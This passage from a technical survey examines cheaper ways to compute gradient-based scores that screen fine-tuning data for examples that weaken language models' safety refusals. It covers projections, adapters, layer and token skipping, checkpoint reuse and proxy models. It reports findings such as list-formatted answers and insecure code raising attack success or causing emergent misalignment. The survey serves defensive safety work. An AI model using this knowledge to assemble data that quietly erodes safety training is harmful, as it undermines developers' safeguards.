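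Without a warm-up, selection was hardly better than chance. But the versions without a warm-up also used plain gradients instead of Adam updates, and a single model instead of four checkpoints, so the table doesn't isolate the warm-up's effect. Safety screening may also have less need for a warm-up. GradShield's filter works well even though it scores data using only the model before fine-tuning. The goal of screening is to find out how training would move the model away from its current refusals, and gradients at the starting point are directly relevant to that.

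Adapters save much more storage than computation, because the backward pass must still go through the frozen layers. *LESSER* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula under which each LESS checkpoint takes about 4.9 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, including the projection, compared with 6 for full gradients without projection.

*Influcoder* (2026) trains a small encoder to reproduce influence rankings, using the cosines of projected adapter gradients as ground truth. An encoder that matched these rankings perfectly would also reproduce any errors that come from using adapters.

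### Projecting both sides of a full gradient

Choe and colleagues use the outer-product form of a linear layer's gradient, G = Σₜ δₜaₜᵀ summed over the tokens t, in a method called LoGra. They shorten the inputs with one random matrix, P_in, and the output gradients with another, P_out, and only then multiply:

Σₜ (P_out δₜ)(P_in aₜ)ᵀ = P_out G P_inᵀ

This gives the same result as projecting G from both sides, without ever building G. The random matrices are also far smaller. For a model with eight billion parameters and features of about 4,000 numbers, Choe and colleagues estimate that these matrices take up about 1 GB, compared with 128 TB for a matrix that projects the whole gradient at once.

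LoGra resembles an adapter with a third matrix in the middle. It replaces W with W + P_outᵀ C P_in and starts C at zero, so the model's output doesn't change. By the same rule as for LoRA, the gradient for C is P_out G P_inᵀ. Because the outer matrices are random and fixed, this projects the full gradient G on both sides without a warm-up run. LoGra therefore matches full scoring more closely than LoRA does when the developer will update all the weights.

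Shared structure also adds noise to LoGra's estimates. For two one-token gradients of length one, the true inner product is (a·a′)(δ·δ′), and LoGra estimates the two factors separately. With 32 numbers per side, each factor has an error of about 1/√32, or 0.18. If both true factors are zero, the product has an error of about 0.03, the same as for a dense projection to 1,024 numbers. If the inputs have a cosine of 0.9 and the output gradients are unrelated, the error is about 0.16. Two examples with similar instructions could therefore get a noisier score in a given layer than two unrelated ones, although averaging over layers reduces the difference.

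Choe and colleagues also tried replacing the random matrices with ones built from the directions in which a layer's inputs and output gradients vary most. This predicted the results of retraining better than random matrices did for two small image classifiers, but worse for GPT-2, a language model. They suspect that their way of finding the directions didn't suit GPT-2's architecture, and they used random matrices for larger models.

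### Keeping only the leading factors

LoGra's features still took up 3.5 TB for a billion tokens in Choe and colleagues' test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Li and colleagues compress them further in LoRIF. They approximate each layer's projected matrix M by the outer product uvᵀ with the smallest squared error, and store only u and v. SimpleLoRIF, Reddy and colleagues' safety filter, uses 32 × 32 matrices, so it stores 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. It also covers only the last four blocks of the model.

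The program can compare two examples without rebuilding their matrices, because the inner product of two outer products is the product of two ordinary inner products:

score(z, z′) = Σ over layers of (u·u′)(v·v′)

For example, let u = (1, 2) and v = (2, 1), so that uvᵀ has rows (2, 1) and (4, 2). Let u′ = (1, 1) and v′ = (3, −1), so that u′v′ᵀ has rows (3, −1) and (3, −1). Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives 6 − 1 + 12 − 2 = 15. The factors give the same result with less work, since u·u′ = 3, v·v′ = 5, and 3 × 5 = 15.

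The formula is exact for the stored factors, but the factors leave out part of M. Suppose M has rows (3, 0) and (0, 2). The best single outer product keeps the 3 and drops the 2. If a reference matrix has a 1 in the bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere, its true inner product with M is 2, but the stored factors give 0. If a training example mostly teaches something harmless but also pushes the model slightly towards compliance, the stored factors could likewise omit the second effect.

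Li and colleagues found that one pair of factors accounted for 39% of the squared size of the projected gradients in OLMo-3-7B's attention layers and 31% in its feed-forward layers. In the 70-billion-parameter Apertus, the shares were 74% and 55%. They also compared linear datamodeling scores (LDS) on GPT-2 small across projection sizes and numbers of factor pairs. Every version included a curvature correction, and the third column gives the number of directions it used.

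| Each side of the gradient shortened by | Factor pairs kept | Curvature directions | LDS | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | All | 16,384 | 0.388 | 2,298 GiB |
| 4 times | 32 | 16,384 | 0.343 | 511 GiB |
| 4 times | 16 | 16,384 | 0.306 | 256 GiB |
| 4 times | All | 4,096 | 0.353 | 2,298 GiB |
| 4 times | 1 | 4,096 | 0.207 | 17 GiB |
| 16 times | All | 2,048 | 0.208 | 144 GiB |
| 16 times | 1 | 2,048 | 0.139 | 4 GiB |

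Keeping only one pair of factors lowers the score by about 40% at the larger projection size. But a large projection with one pair scores as well as a small projection with all its pairs, and needs about an eighth of the storage. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using storage for a larger projection before adding more pairs.

SimpleLoRIF goes against that advice by combining a small projection with a single pair. Li and colleagues tested a configuration with 32 × 32 matrices in the attention layers of OLMo-3-7B. They took one training step on the eight highest-ranked examples for a query and measured how much the probability of the query's answer rose. It rose by 0.55% with all factors, 0.50% with one pair, and 0.99% with one pair and a projection eight times longer on each side. However, Reddy and colleagues found that projection size had little effect when they used gradient features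 to predict which mathematics questions a model would newly answer correctly after training. Their test measured only how close each question was to its nearest training example, so it may need less precision than ranking a million candidates.

### When a filter can drop the curvature correction

LoRIF's full score includes a curvature correction, which reduces the weight of directions that many training gradients share. Let σᵢ² be the sum of the squared components of all the training gradients along principal direction i, and let gᵢ and gᵢ′ be the components of two examples' features along it. With a damping constant λ, the corrected score for a layer is

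Σᵢ gᵢgᵢ′ / (σᵢ² + λ)

An exact calculation for GPT-2 small at the largest projection size would need more than 80 GB for a single layer's curvature matrix. Li and colleagues therefore keep only the q directions with the largest σᵢ² and treat the rest as zero. The score then becomes the plain inner product minus a correction:

(1/λ) [g·g′ − Σᵢ≤q σᵢ²/(σᵢ² + λ) gᵢgᵢ′]

Reddy and colleagues leave the correction out because they need only a ranking, but the correction can change the ranking. Suppose λ = 1, σ² is 9 in the first direction and 0 in the second, and the reference gradient is (1, 1). Without the correction, a candidate with gradient (3, 0) scores 3 and a candidate with gradient (0, 1) scores 1. With the correction, they score 0.3 and 1, so their order reverses.

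The effect can be large in practice. With the same projection on GPT-2 small, Li and colleagues obtained an LDS of 0.058 from plain inner products and 0.312 with the correction. On OLMo-3-7B, the correction raised the gain in probability after one training step from 0.41% to 0.55%. The gradients in the plain inner products were not scaled to length one, so examples with large gradients may have dominated the results. Cosines would probably lose less from leaving out the correction.

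A filter can safely drop the correction when λ is much larger than every σᵢ², because the correction then divides all scores by nearly the same number. It can also drop the correction when σᵢ² is similar in all the directions that distinguish the candidates. The two-sided safety score may need the correction less than other scores, since its subtraction already removes much of what ordinary answers have in common. Reddy and colleagues' tuning experiments didn't test this, because they varied the projection, layers, tokens and model size but not the correction.

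Compute and memory aren't strong reasons to omit the curvature correction at SimpleLoRIF's size. The curvature matrix for each layer's 1,024 numbers has about a million entries and takes up 4 MB. A screener could apply its inverse once to the reference, giving a corrected 32 × 32 matrix Q, and then score each candidate as uᵀQv, summed over layers. Checking whether the correction changes the list of examples to remove would then take little compute.

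### Tests of adapters against full gradients

A direct test would score the same examples at the same checkpoint with adapter gradients and with full gradients, then compare the rankings. None of the studies described here does this with a safety reference, so the evidence for adapters is indirect.

The closest large comparison, by Zhang, Wong and colleagues, is between complete pipelines. They selected instruction data with LESS and with a method that uses only the output layer of the base model. When each method selected 5,000 examples from a pool of 197,196 for Llama-2-7B, the two selections shared about 360 examples (7%) on average, compared with about 130 expected by chance. But across 60 combinations of model, task and selection size, the scores of the resulting models differed by only 1.3 points on average. The pipelines differ in their layers, checkpoints and treatment of Adam, so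 the small overlap can't be attributed to adapters. The comparison does show that similar performance after training is poor evidence of similar rankings.

Adapters may make the gradients of different kinds of examples more similar. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) groups examples by whether human annotators agreed on them and compares the groups' gradients in RoBERTa, a small language model. During training with a rank-4 adapter, the two groups' average gradients had a cosine of about 0.80. With full fine-tuning, the cosine fell to about 0.25 by the middle of training. The models were trained separately with one random seed, so part of the gap may reflect differences in what they had learned. But if adapters also made the gradients of harmful and safe reference answers more similar, h − s would become shorter and noise would affect the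 ranking more.

Adapter rank seems to matter most for the highest-scoring examples. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) uses adapter gradients to detect whether a text was in a model's pre-training data. On LLaMA-7B, the AUC was 0.96 at ranks 16 and 8 and 0.95 at rank 4, but when false positives were limited to 5% of the other texts, the share of pre-training texts found fell from 84% at rank 16 to 77% at rank 4. The random seed had little effect, with AUCs between 0.962 and 0.967 for four seeds. Full-parameter training gave slightly worse results than adapters on two smaller datasets. The method measures how gradients deviate between familiar and unfamiliar texts and doesn't compare candidates with a reference set, so these results may not carry over to safety scores.

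A higher rank can make a curvature correction less accurate. *DataInf* (2023) approximates influence functions for adapters, and its correlation with the exact values generally fell as the rank rose from 1 to 4. The exact values covered only the adapter's parameters, so even a perfect correlation would not show whether the results agree with those from full gradients.

Inner products between a trained adapter's gradients also depend on how scale is divided between its factors A and B, a problem full gradients don't have. Multiplying A by a constant c and dividing B by c leaves the product BA, and therefore the model, unchanged, but it multiplies the gradient for B by c and divides the gradient for A by c. If B's gradients contribute X to an inner product and A's contribute Y, the total changes from X + Y to c²X + Y/c². Take one candidate with X = 1 and Y = 3 and another with X = 2 and Y =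 1. At c = 1 their scores are 4 and 3, so the first ranks higher. At c = 2 they are 4.75 and 8.25, so the second does.

*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) examines this ambiguity in six trained adapters. Rescaling the factors changed none of the models' predictions, but it made gradient-based measures of each rank component's importance unstable. Putting the two factors on a common scale removed the effect of rescaling, but not the effect of rotating the components, which also leaves BA unchanged. Rotation doesn't affect a plain inner product, but it can affect LESS, because Adam rescales each parameter separately. A screener using plain adapter gradients could therefore balance A and B before scoring, or score at the standard initialization, where B is zero and, within a single layer, rescaling A can't change the order of the candidates.

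## Which layers, tokens, checkpoints and examples can be skipped?

Adapters and low-rank factors make each gradient smaller, but the model still has to process every token of every example at every checkpoint. A screener can reduce that work by skipping lower layers, later tokens, some checkpoints or some examples.

### Backpropagating through the top layers only

A transformer is a stack of similar blocks. The forward pass runs up the stack to the loss, and the backward pass runs back down. A linear layer's gradient combines its inputs a, which the forward pass has already computed, with its output gradients δ, which depend only on the layers above. A program that needs gradients for only the top four blocks can therefore stop the backward pass after those blocks. It still has to run the whole forward pass, because the top blocks take their inputs from the blocks below.

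The backward pass normally takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. If the forward pass takes 1 unit, gradients for all L blocks take 3 units, and gradients for only the top N blocks take about 1 + 2N/L. Qwen 3 0.6B, the small model that Reddy and colleagues used to score Tulu 3, has 28 blocks, so gradients for the top four take about 1.3 units, or 57% less. The screener still has to run the full forward pass, so skipping layers can reduce this compute by at most a factor of three.

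Reddy and colleagues' filter, SimpleLoRIF, runs the backward pass through the last four blocks and stores one pair of LoRIF's factors for each linear layer in them. The reference set is 43,469 unsafe answers, without safe counterparts. The filter groups these answers into clusters and compares each candidate with the average of each cluster, so it can match a candidate to the kind of harm it most resembles instead of to an average of all kinds. The average of several outer products uvᵀ is usually not an outer product. But inner products are linear, so a candidate's score against the average equals the mean of its scores against the cluster's members, which the program can compute from the stored factors.

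Reddy and colleagues chose four blocks based on the same mathematics test they had used to compare projection sizes. Two blocks gave an AUC of 0.65 and four gave 0.684, while using six or eight added little. The test contained no harmful requests or refusals, so it doesn't show that four blocks are enough for safety screening.

They also report a 91.53% speedup over the version that uses all blocks. If this means that the program processed 1.92 times as many examples per hour, it fits the arithmetic above. If it means that the running time fell by 91.53%, the program became about 12 times faster, and most of the gain must have come from something else. It possibly came from compressing gradients in fewer layers, or from keeping activations in memory only for the selected blocks, which leaves room for larger batches.

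Evidence on which layers matter for safety is mixed. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared examples' gradients with the direction from a safety-trained model back to its pre-trained version. They found that examples with large gradients aligned with this direction differently from examples with moderate gradients in the final layer, but they detected no difference in the middle layers. This supports using the final layer, although the effects were modest and appeared in different parts of that layer in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

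In DataShield, Zhang and colleagues found that the increase in compliance after fine-tuning begins in the middle layers' activations. They therefore chose a layer by how well its activations separate compliance from refusal, whereas Reddy and colleagues chose layers by the computing resources each layer required. The top blocks receive the middle layers' activations as inputs, so their gradients contain some of this information, but those gradients don't show how an example would change the middle layers' weights.

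### Reading only the start of an answer

He and colleagues compute the loss over the first ten tokens of each answer because the opening often shows whether the model is refusing or helping. They suggest that seemingly harmless examples may weaken safety by replacing an apologetic opening with one such as "1. The first step is". In support of this, they found that rewriting the answers of 100 random Alpaca examples as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start, raised the ASR after fine-tuning from 13.0% to 55.5%.

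Truncating each answer to its first ten tokens reduces computation if the program drops the rest before the forward pass. This doesn't change the loss on those ten tokens, because a language model predicts each token only from earlier ones. An example with a 100-token instruction and a 300-token answer shrinks from 400 tokens to 110, while one with a 400-token instruction and a 20-token answer shrinks only from 420 to 410. The gradient feature has the same length regardless of the number of tokens.

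Truncation also gives the opening more weight, since the first ten tokens of a 300-token answer otherwise count for only a thirtieth of its average loss. Xia and colleagues warn that averaging over a long answer can make the gradient ambiguous, so a short prefix may give a clearer signal about refusal. But a prefix can be too short. When He and colleagues scored examples on their first ten tokens, the 100 highest-scoring examples led to an ASR of 54.8%, compared with 44.8% when they used five. They did not test whole answers.

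The main objection to scoring only the first few answer tokens is that the score ignores everything after them. Two examples with the same instruction and the same first ten answer tokens get the same score, even if one continues with safe advice and the other with instructions for a crime. Code can begin normally and contain a security flaw fifty lines down. Zhang and colleagues also found that the examples that most weaken safety tend to have longer answers, of which ten tokens are a small part. The openings of those answers may still be what weakens safety, so their length alone doesn't show that the later tokens matter.

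Reddy and colleagues found truncation effective in their mathematics test, but they considered it risky and unlikely to work for longer documents, so SimpleLoRIF uses whole examples. In NuminaMath, a part of Tulu 3 in which a model solves problems by writing and running code, error messages from failed code were about 1.7 times as common in the examples SimpleLoRIF removed as in the others. Reddy and colleagues don't claim that these errors weaken refusals, but a ten-token filter would usually miss them because they appear only after the model has written some code.

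A screener can truncate the references without truncating the candidates. GradShield's reference, for example, depends only on how the model starts its response to one harmful request. Comparing it with the gradient of a candidate's whole answer can detect later tokens that make the model more likely to begin by complying, but could miss tokens that teach harmful content without changing how the model begins its response.

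### One checkpoint or several

He et al. score examples once, using the model before fine-tuning. This needs no warm-up run and is reasonable for their experiments, which fine-tune on only 100 examples. Xia et al. tested LESS with one checkpoint instead of its usual four. It averaged 47.8 over their three benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for four checkpoints and 46.0 for random selection. One checkpoint kept about half of the gain over random selection with a quarter of the gradient computation, or about 12 hours on one A100 instead of 48. Xia et al. suspect that the other checkpoints help because gradients change substantially early in instruction tuning.

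Those benchmarks measure useful skills, and none of the safety filters described here has had a comparable test. He et al. noticed that the damage depends on the training settings. The examples they selected from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did much less harm when they fine-tuned with batches of 50 than with batches of 10 or 20. They suggest using more checkpoints in future work to find examples that are harmful under many settings.

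Screening at a starting checkpoint can miss a dangerous pattern entirely, as an experiment by Reddy and colleagues shows. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated questions. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 matching secure code examples with the gradients of harmful answers that had nothing to do with code. The table gives the AUC for separating insecure from secure code.

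| Model | AUC before fine-tuning on insecure code | AUC after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |

In the Mistral model, gradients at the start of training ranked insecure code slightly below secure code, although training on the insecure code later made the model misbehave. However, the second column comes from models that had already trained on the whole insecure dataset, which screening is meant to prevent. A warm-up run on a small random sample might not change the model enough to reveal the connection between insecure code and misbehavior.

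### Reusing gradients from an earlier checkpoint

If several checkpoints are worth using, a screener doesn't have to recompute every gradient at each one. *Refreshing LESS, Selecting Better* (Su, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) presents Cached Diverse Influence Selection (CDIS), which recomputes the reference gradients at a new checkpoint and compares them with candidate features stored at an earlier one. This takes little compute because the reference set is small.

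The test used two models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B, and pools of 10,000 examples, half from GSM8K and half from a general instruction dataset. The task was to select the 1,000 examples most relevant to either GSM8K or MMLU. Rankings based on features stored 40 training steps earlier had a Spearman correlation of 0.952 to 0.991 with rankings based on fresh scores. But the differences moved enough examples across the cut-off that the top 1,000 missed between 10% and 22% of the examples that fresh scores would have selected.

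CDIS corrects the top of the ranking in four steps:

1. It scores every candidate by the inner product of its stored feature with the new reference gradient.
2. It takes the highest-scoring fraction p of the candidates, computes their gradients at the new checkpoint and stores these in place of the old ones.
3. On these refreshed candidates, it fits a straight line that converts old scores to new ones.
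4. It gives each refreshed candidate its exact new score and each of the others its converted old score.

When 30% of the examples were refreshed (p = 0.3), the top 1,000 matched full recomputation exactly in all seven settings where the stored features came from step 80 and were 40 steps old. Computing the candidates' gradients took 1,087 seconds instead of 3,936 on the Qwen model, a speedup of 3.6 times, and was 3.5 times faster on the Llama model. Refreshing 30% of the examples should give a speedup of only 3.3 times, but the refreshed examples were shorter than average. Refreshing a random 30% instead recovered only 89% to 92% of the top 1,000.

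### When a partial refresh is enough

Su and colleagues prove that the refresh recovers the exact top k if it includes every candidate whose converted old score is at least τ − ε. Here τ is the lowest fresh score in the true top k, and ε is the largest difference between any candidate's fresh score and its converted old score.

A candidate in the true top k has a fresh score of at least τ, so its converted old score is at least τ − ε, and the method refreshes it. A candidate that the method doesn't refresh has a converted old score below τ − ε, which is too low to put it in the top k by mistake.

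For example, take five candidates, of which the developer wants the top two:

| Candidate | Converted old score | Fresh score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The true top two are A and C, so τ is 0.80. The largest error is 0.12, for E, so the method has to refresh every candidate with an old score of at least 0.68. Refreshing those candidates, A, B and C, gives the correct top two. If the method refreshed only A and B, C would keep its old score of 0.70, and B would take its place in the top two with its refreshed score of 0.72.

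The refreshed fraction must therefore exceed the selected fraction by a margin that grows with the errors and with the number of candidates just below the cut-off. Su and colleagues refresh 30% to select 10%, a margin of 20 percentage points. Reddy and colleagues remove 20% of Tulu 3, so the same margin would require refreshing 40%, which limits the reduction in computation to a factor of 2.5 at each later checkpoint.

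A screener can't verify the condition directly, because τ and ε depend on fresh scores for the whole pool. Su and colleagues instead measure the Spearman correlation between the refreshed candidates' old and new scores, which takes almost no extra computation. A low correlation means the stored features are too old or come from an unstable part of training, and the screener should refresh more examples. The table shows the share of the true top 1,000 that each version recovered.

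| Model | Steps of the old and new checkpoints | Check | No refresh | Refresh 10% | Refresh 20% | Refresh 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, pool 0 | 80 and 120 | 0.958 | 88.9% | 92.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen, pool 0 | 80 and 120 | 0.912 | 85.6% | 89.4% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Qwen, pool 1 | 80 and 120 | 0.810 | 78.2% | 82.9% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Qwen, pool 0 | 80 and 320 | 0.687 | 68.8% | not reported | not reported | 98.1% |
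| Qwen, pool 0 | 40 and 120 | 0.589 | 60.3% | 66.1% | 79.5% | 90.4% |

Features from step 40 worked worse on the Qwen model because that model was still changing quickly. Across 14 pairs of checkpoints, a 30% refresh recovered at least 95% of the top 1,000 except in the four pairs where the check was below 0.65. The correlation over the whole pool would have been a poor warning, because it was still 0.91 between steps 40 and 80, when the old features recovered only 63% of the top 1,000. The 0.65 cut-off comes from these same 14 pairs, so other data may need a different one.

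The check covers only candidates with high old scores, so it misses examples that looked harmless at the earlier checkpoint but became dangerous later, as insecure code did in the Mistral model. Also refreshing the scores of a small random sample would catch some of these examples if they were common, but probably not if they were rare.

CDIS also needs a full set of stored features before it can save any computation, so it doesn't help a screener who scores only once, as He and colleagues do. In a test with four checkpoints, Su and colleagues computed all the features at one checkpoint and refreshed 30% at each of the other three, an average of 1.9 features per example instead of 4. The combined score from all four checkpoints recovered 99.9% of the top 1,000.

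Recovering the full ranking is useful only if that ranking selects good training data. With GSM8K as the target, the 1,000 highest-scoring examples all came from GSM8K rather than the general dataset. Training on them gave 26.3% accuracy on GSM8K's test questions, compared with 38.9% for random examples. When Su and colleagues instead selected fixed numbers of examples from each source and length group, accuracy was 55.3% with full recomputation and 51.0% with CDIS, a difference about as large as the standard deviation between training runs.

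With these quotas, refreshing the top 30% within each group works better than refreshing the top 30% of the whole pool. Refreshing within groups recovered 92% to 100% of the selection made with quotas, while refreshing across the pool recovered only 77% to 94% because the highest-scoring examples came mostly from one source. A safety filter could similarly remove most of one source if the reference answers resemble that source in format. Su and colleagues tested only mathematics and general knowledge, so it is unknown how quickly safety scores become outdated.

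### Scoring only some of the examples

Methods that score only part of a dataset mostly come from data selection, where the developer wants the best 5% or 10% for training. Unscored examples stay out of the training set, so skipping one does little harm. In safety screening, by contrast, the developer trains on everything the filter doesn't remove, so a dangerous example that the screener never scores gets into the training set unless the developer also discards all the unscored examples.

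One approach is to compute gradients for a small number of landmark examples and estimate the influence of the rest. In *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation*, Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025) first compute an embedding, a vector that represents an example, for every candidate. The embeddings come from Jacobian-vector products, which measure how a model's internal outputs change when its parameters move in a chosen direction. These products take little compute and don't require a backward pass. The researchers then compute gradients for 4,096 landmarks and use the embeddings to estimate the other examples' influence from that of the landmarks. For instance, if an example's embedding is 70% one landmark's embedding and 30% another's, and those landmarks have influence scores of 0.06 and −0.02, the example's estimated score is 0.7 × 0.06 − 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.036.

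On Tulu V2, an earlier version of Tulu 3, this method matched or exceeded existing selection methods in most cases and made embedding and selection up to 3.5 times faster. The tasks tested general knowledge, mathematics, code and similar skills. But in safety screening, a rare kind of dangerous example may have no landmark near it. If a dataset of a million examples contains 100 of that kind and the landmarks are chosen at random, the chance that none of the 100 is a landmark is about two thirds. Their scores then depend entirely on how well the low-compute embedding relates them to other kinds of examples.

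Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ClusterUCB*, group examples by their gradients and spend most of the computation on promising groups. After 20 training steps, they compute a gradient for every example and divide the examples into 150 clusters. At later checkpoints they score only 20% of the examples. They spend the first 5% of this budget on all clusters in proportion to their size. After that, they repeatedly draw an example from the cluster with the highest value of

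U = mean score + standard deviation of the scores

Adding the standard deviation favours clusters that may contain a few very high scores. For example, a cluster with a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01 has a U of 0.04. One with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.04 has a U of 0.06, so the program draws from it first.

Applied to LESS with Llama-2-7B, this method gave an average score of 36.8 over four benchmarks of knowledge, question answering, mathematics and programming. Scoring all examples gave 36.3, and scoring a random 20% gave 34.6. The clustering still needs one gradient for every example. With four later checkpoints, the total is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 gradients per example instead of 4, a reduction of about 2.2 times. As with CDIS, a screener who needs only one checkpoint saves no computation.

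ClusterUCB could also overlook a few dangerous examples in a large harmless cluster. The initial draws cover 1% of the data, or about 10 examples from a cluster of 1,000. If 10 of those 1,000 are dangerous, the initial draws have about a 90% chance of missing them all. The cluster then looks safe, and ClusterUCB may never return to it. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Nikdan and colleagues tested their methods on safety.

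### Filtering by loss before computing gradients

A loss filter is simpler, because the forward pass already gives each example's loss. Bach and colleagues drop the examples in a batch whose losses are more than one standard deviation from the mean. They regard examples with very low losses as memorized and those with very high losses as outliers. They compute gradients only for the remaining examples, which make up about 68% of the batch, as expected for a normal distribution. They then train on those whose gradient norms are closest to the median.

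The saving in total computation is smaller. If a forward pass takes 1 unit of computation and a backward pass takes 2, the filtered version uses 1 + 0.68 × 2 = 2.36 units per example instead of 3, a saving of 21%. This assumes that the program keeps the activations from the forward pass until it has decided which examples to drop. If it has to repeat the forward pass for the remaining examples, it uses 1 + 0.68 × 3 = 3.04 units, slightly more than without the filter.

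Bach and colleagues tested their method on safety by training Qwen3-4B on four tasks in sequence. The ASR was 6.0%, compared with 16.6% for ordinary fine-tuning and 11.8% for training on random subsets. These figures are for the whole procedure, so they don't show how much the loss filter contributes. Unlike the safety score, the method uses the length of each gradient, which He and colleagues deliberately remove by scaling, and makes no comparison with harmful answers. Every example that the loss filter drops is also excluded from training, so a dangerous example can't get through by being dropped. If a screener used the filter only to decide which examples to score, the dropped examples could enter training without being checked.

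Hidden activations also need only a forward pass, so they could be used to filter examples before computing gradients, but they can rank the examples in the wrong order. When He and colleagues used activations to rank GSM8K problems, fine-tuning on the 100 ranked most dangerous gave an attack success rate of 18.3%, while the 100 ranked safest gave 47.3%. Computing gradients only for the top-ranked examples would have skipped the more harmful group.

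## Can an existing smaller model do the scoring?

The shortcuts described so far all compute gradients with the target model. A developer can instead score the data with an existing smaller model, such as a chat model with one billion parameters in place of one with 13 billion. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so this proxy model needs about a thirteenth as much.

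The two models' gradients have different numbers of entries, and those entries refer to different parameters, so a screener can't compare a candidate's gradient from one model with a reference gradient from the other. Both gradients have to come from the proxy, and the screener applies only the resulting ranking to the target. Xia and colleagues' condition for this to work is that the inner products between examples' gradients are roughly equal in the two models. But a screener only needs the scores to have the same order in both models. If three candidates score 0.06, 0.03 and −0.02 on the proxy and 0.20, 0.08 and 0.01 on the target, a filter removes them in the same order with either model.

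### Why the rankings might agree or differ

Two models trained on similar text have probably learned similar associations, for instance between a numbered list and a helpful answer. A fine-tuning example that pushes one towards compliance is then likely to push the other the same way. It also helps if the models share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because the first ten tokens of an answer then cover the same words in both.

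Refusal style matters because it affects the gradients for the safe half of the reference set. He et al. took their safe answers from a safety-trained model such as Llama-2-7B-Chat, and many start with "I cannot fulfill your request, I'm just an AI assistant". A model that normally refuses in these words already gives them a high probability, but in a model that refuses differently, the gradients of the same answers also reflect the unfamiliar wording, which is unrelated to safety.

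Differences in safety training could harm the ranking more. A small model with little safety training answers many harmful requests anyway, so its gradients may be a poor guide to which examples would weaken refusals in a model that does refuse. Differences in ability could also matter. A mathematics problem might mostly teach arithmetic to a small model, while a larger model that can already solve it might mostly learn to answer briefly and directly.

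### Training small and large models on the same data

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether a change in training data affects small and large models alike. They trained language models from scratch on ten datasets. Six came from single sources, such as Wikipedia or books, and four came from methods that select data from a larger pool. For each dataset they trained a reference model with 760 million parameters and several proxies, the smallest with 40 million. They measured every model's loss on six test sets and correlated the proxies' losses with the reference models' across the ten datasets.

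The losses of 57-million-parameter proxies generally correlated highly with those of the reference models, although the proxies used 175 times less training compute. With 370 times less compute, the correlation stayed high on four test sets but was lower on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering. These multiples refer to compute, and the smallest proxy has only 19 times fewer parameters than the reference model. The gap in compute is larger because the smaller models also trained on less text. (The paper's appendix gives different figures for the main comparison, a proxy with 80 million parameters and 85 times less compute.)

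Some proxies correlated well with the reference model even on tasks where the proxies themselves did no better than random guessing. A small model may therefore be able to identify which data would help with a task it can't do itself. This weakens the objection that small models aren't capable enough to do the scoring.

However, this experiment measures the effects of retraining, not gradient scores. It also compares whole datasets as different as encyclopedia articles and documentation for code. A screener has to rank individual examples within one dataset, and their effects are far smaller and more similar.

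In the first of the same paper's two experiments with gradient scores, Khaddaj and colleagues computed TRAK scores on image classifiers of different widths and used them to predict the results of retraining the widest one. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the linear datamodeling score (LDS) fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even with proxies 1,000 times smaller. But the proxies were narrower versions of the target trained on the same images, so they had more in common with it than two separately developed chat models would have with each other. An LDS of 0.2 is also low, and two sets of scores that each predict retraining this weakly could rank the examples quite differently.

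The second experiment, which is closer to screening, used gradient scores from models with 125, 350 and 760 million parameters to choose pre-training data for a 760-million-parameter model. Every proxy's selection beat random data, but the benefit began to fall when the proxy had used about four times less training compute than the target. The two experiments use different measures, so the factors of 4 and 175 are not directly comparable, but they suggest that gradient scores for individual examples transfer across a smaller gap between models than the effects of whole datasets do.

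*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) also reports that a proxy model of a different size remains useful if its architecture resembles the target's. It finds meaningful patterns even in scores from randomly initialized language models. These models have learned nothing, so the patterns must come from the examples themselves, such as from words they share. Two models' rankings could therefore partly agree for reasons unrelated to refusals.

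### Selecting useful data for another model

Xia and colleagues also tested whether LESS can use one model to select training data for another. They selected 5% of their instruction data with Llama-2-7B, then trained the larger Llama-2-13B and another developer's model, Mistral-7B, on that subset. The table shows scores averaged over MMLU, TydiQA and BBH.

| Target model | Random 5% | Selected with Llama-2-7B | Selected with the target model |
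|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 51.1 | 54.0 | 53.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.1 | 59.4 | 59.4 |

The proxy's selections were as useful as the targets' own, and slightly more useful for Llama-2-13B. This doesn't show that the proxy estimated influence on Llama-2-13B more accurately than that model did, because most of the advantage comes from TydiQA, and many different sets of 13,500 examples may be about equally good for training. The savings were also modest, because the proxy is about half the size of Llama-2-13B and about the same size as Mistral-7B.

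Much smaller proxies were less reliable. Xia and colleagues selected data for TydiQA using Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Each result comes from one run.

| Target model | Random 5% | Selected with Pythia-14M | Selected with Pythia-410M | Selected with Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 12.3 | 12.9 | 11.5 | 17.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 27.2 | 27.2 | 28.0 | 30.9 |
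| Pythia-12B | 14.9 | 17.7 | 19.4 | 32.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 52.7 | 48.7 | 53.0 | 51.7 |

The gains in the table from using the 14-million-parameter model to select data for larger Pythia models are small, although Xia and colleagues describe it as an effective selector. For Pythia-6.9B, its selection was no better than random data. Pythia-1B was a better selector, but the size of its gain on Pythia-12B is doubtful because Pythia-12B scored much lower than Pythia-6.9B with random data.

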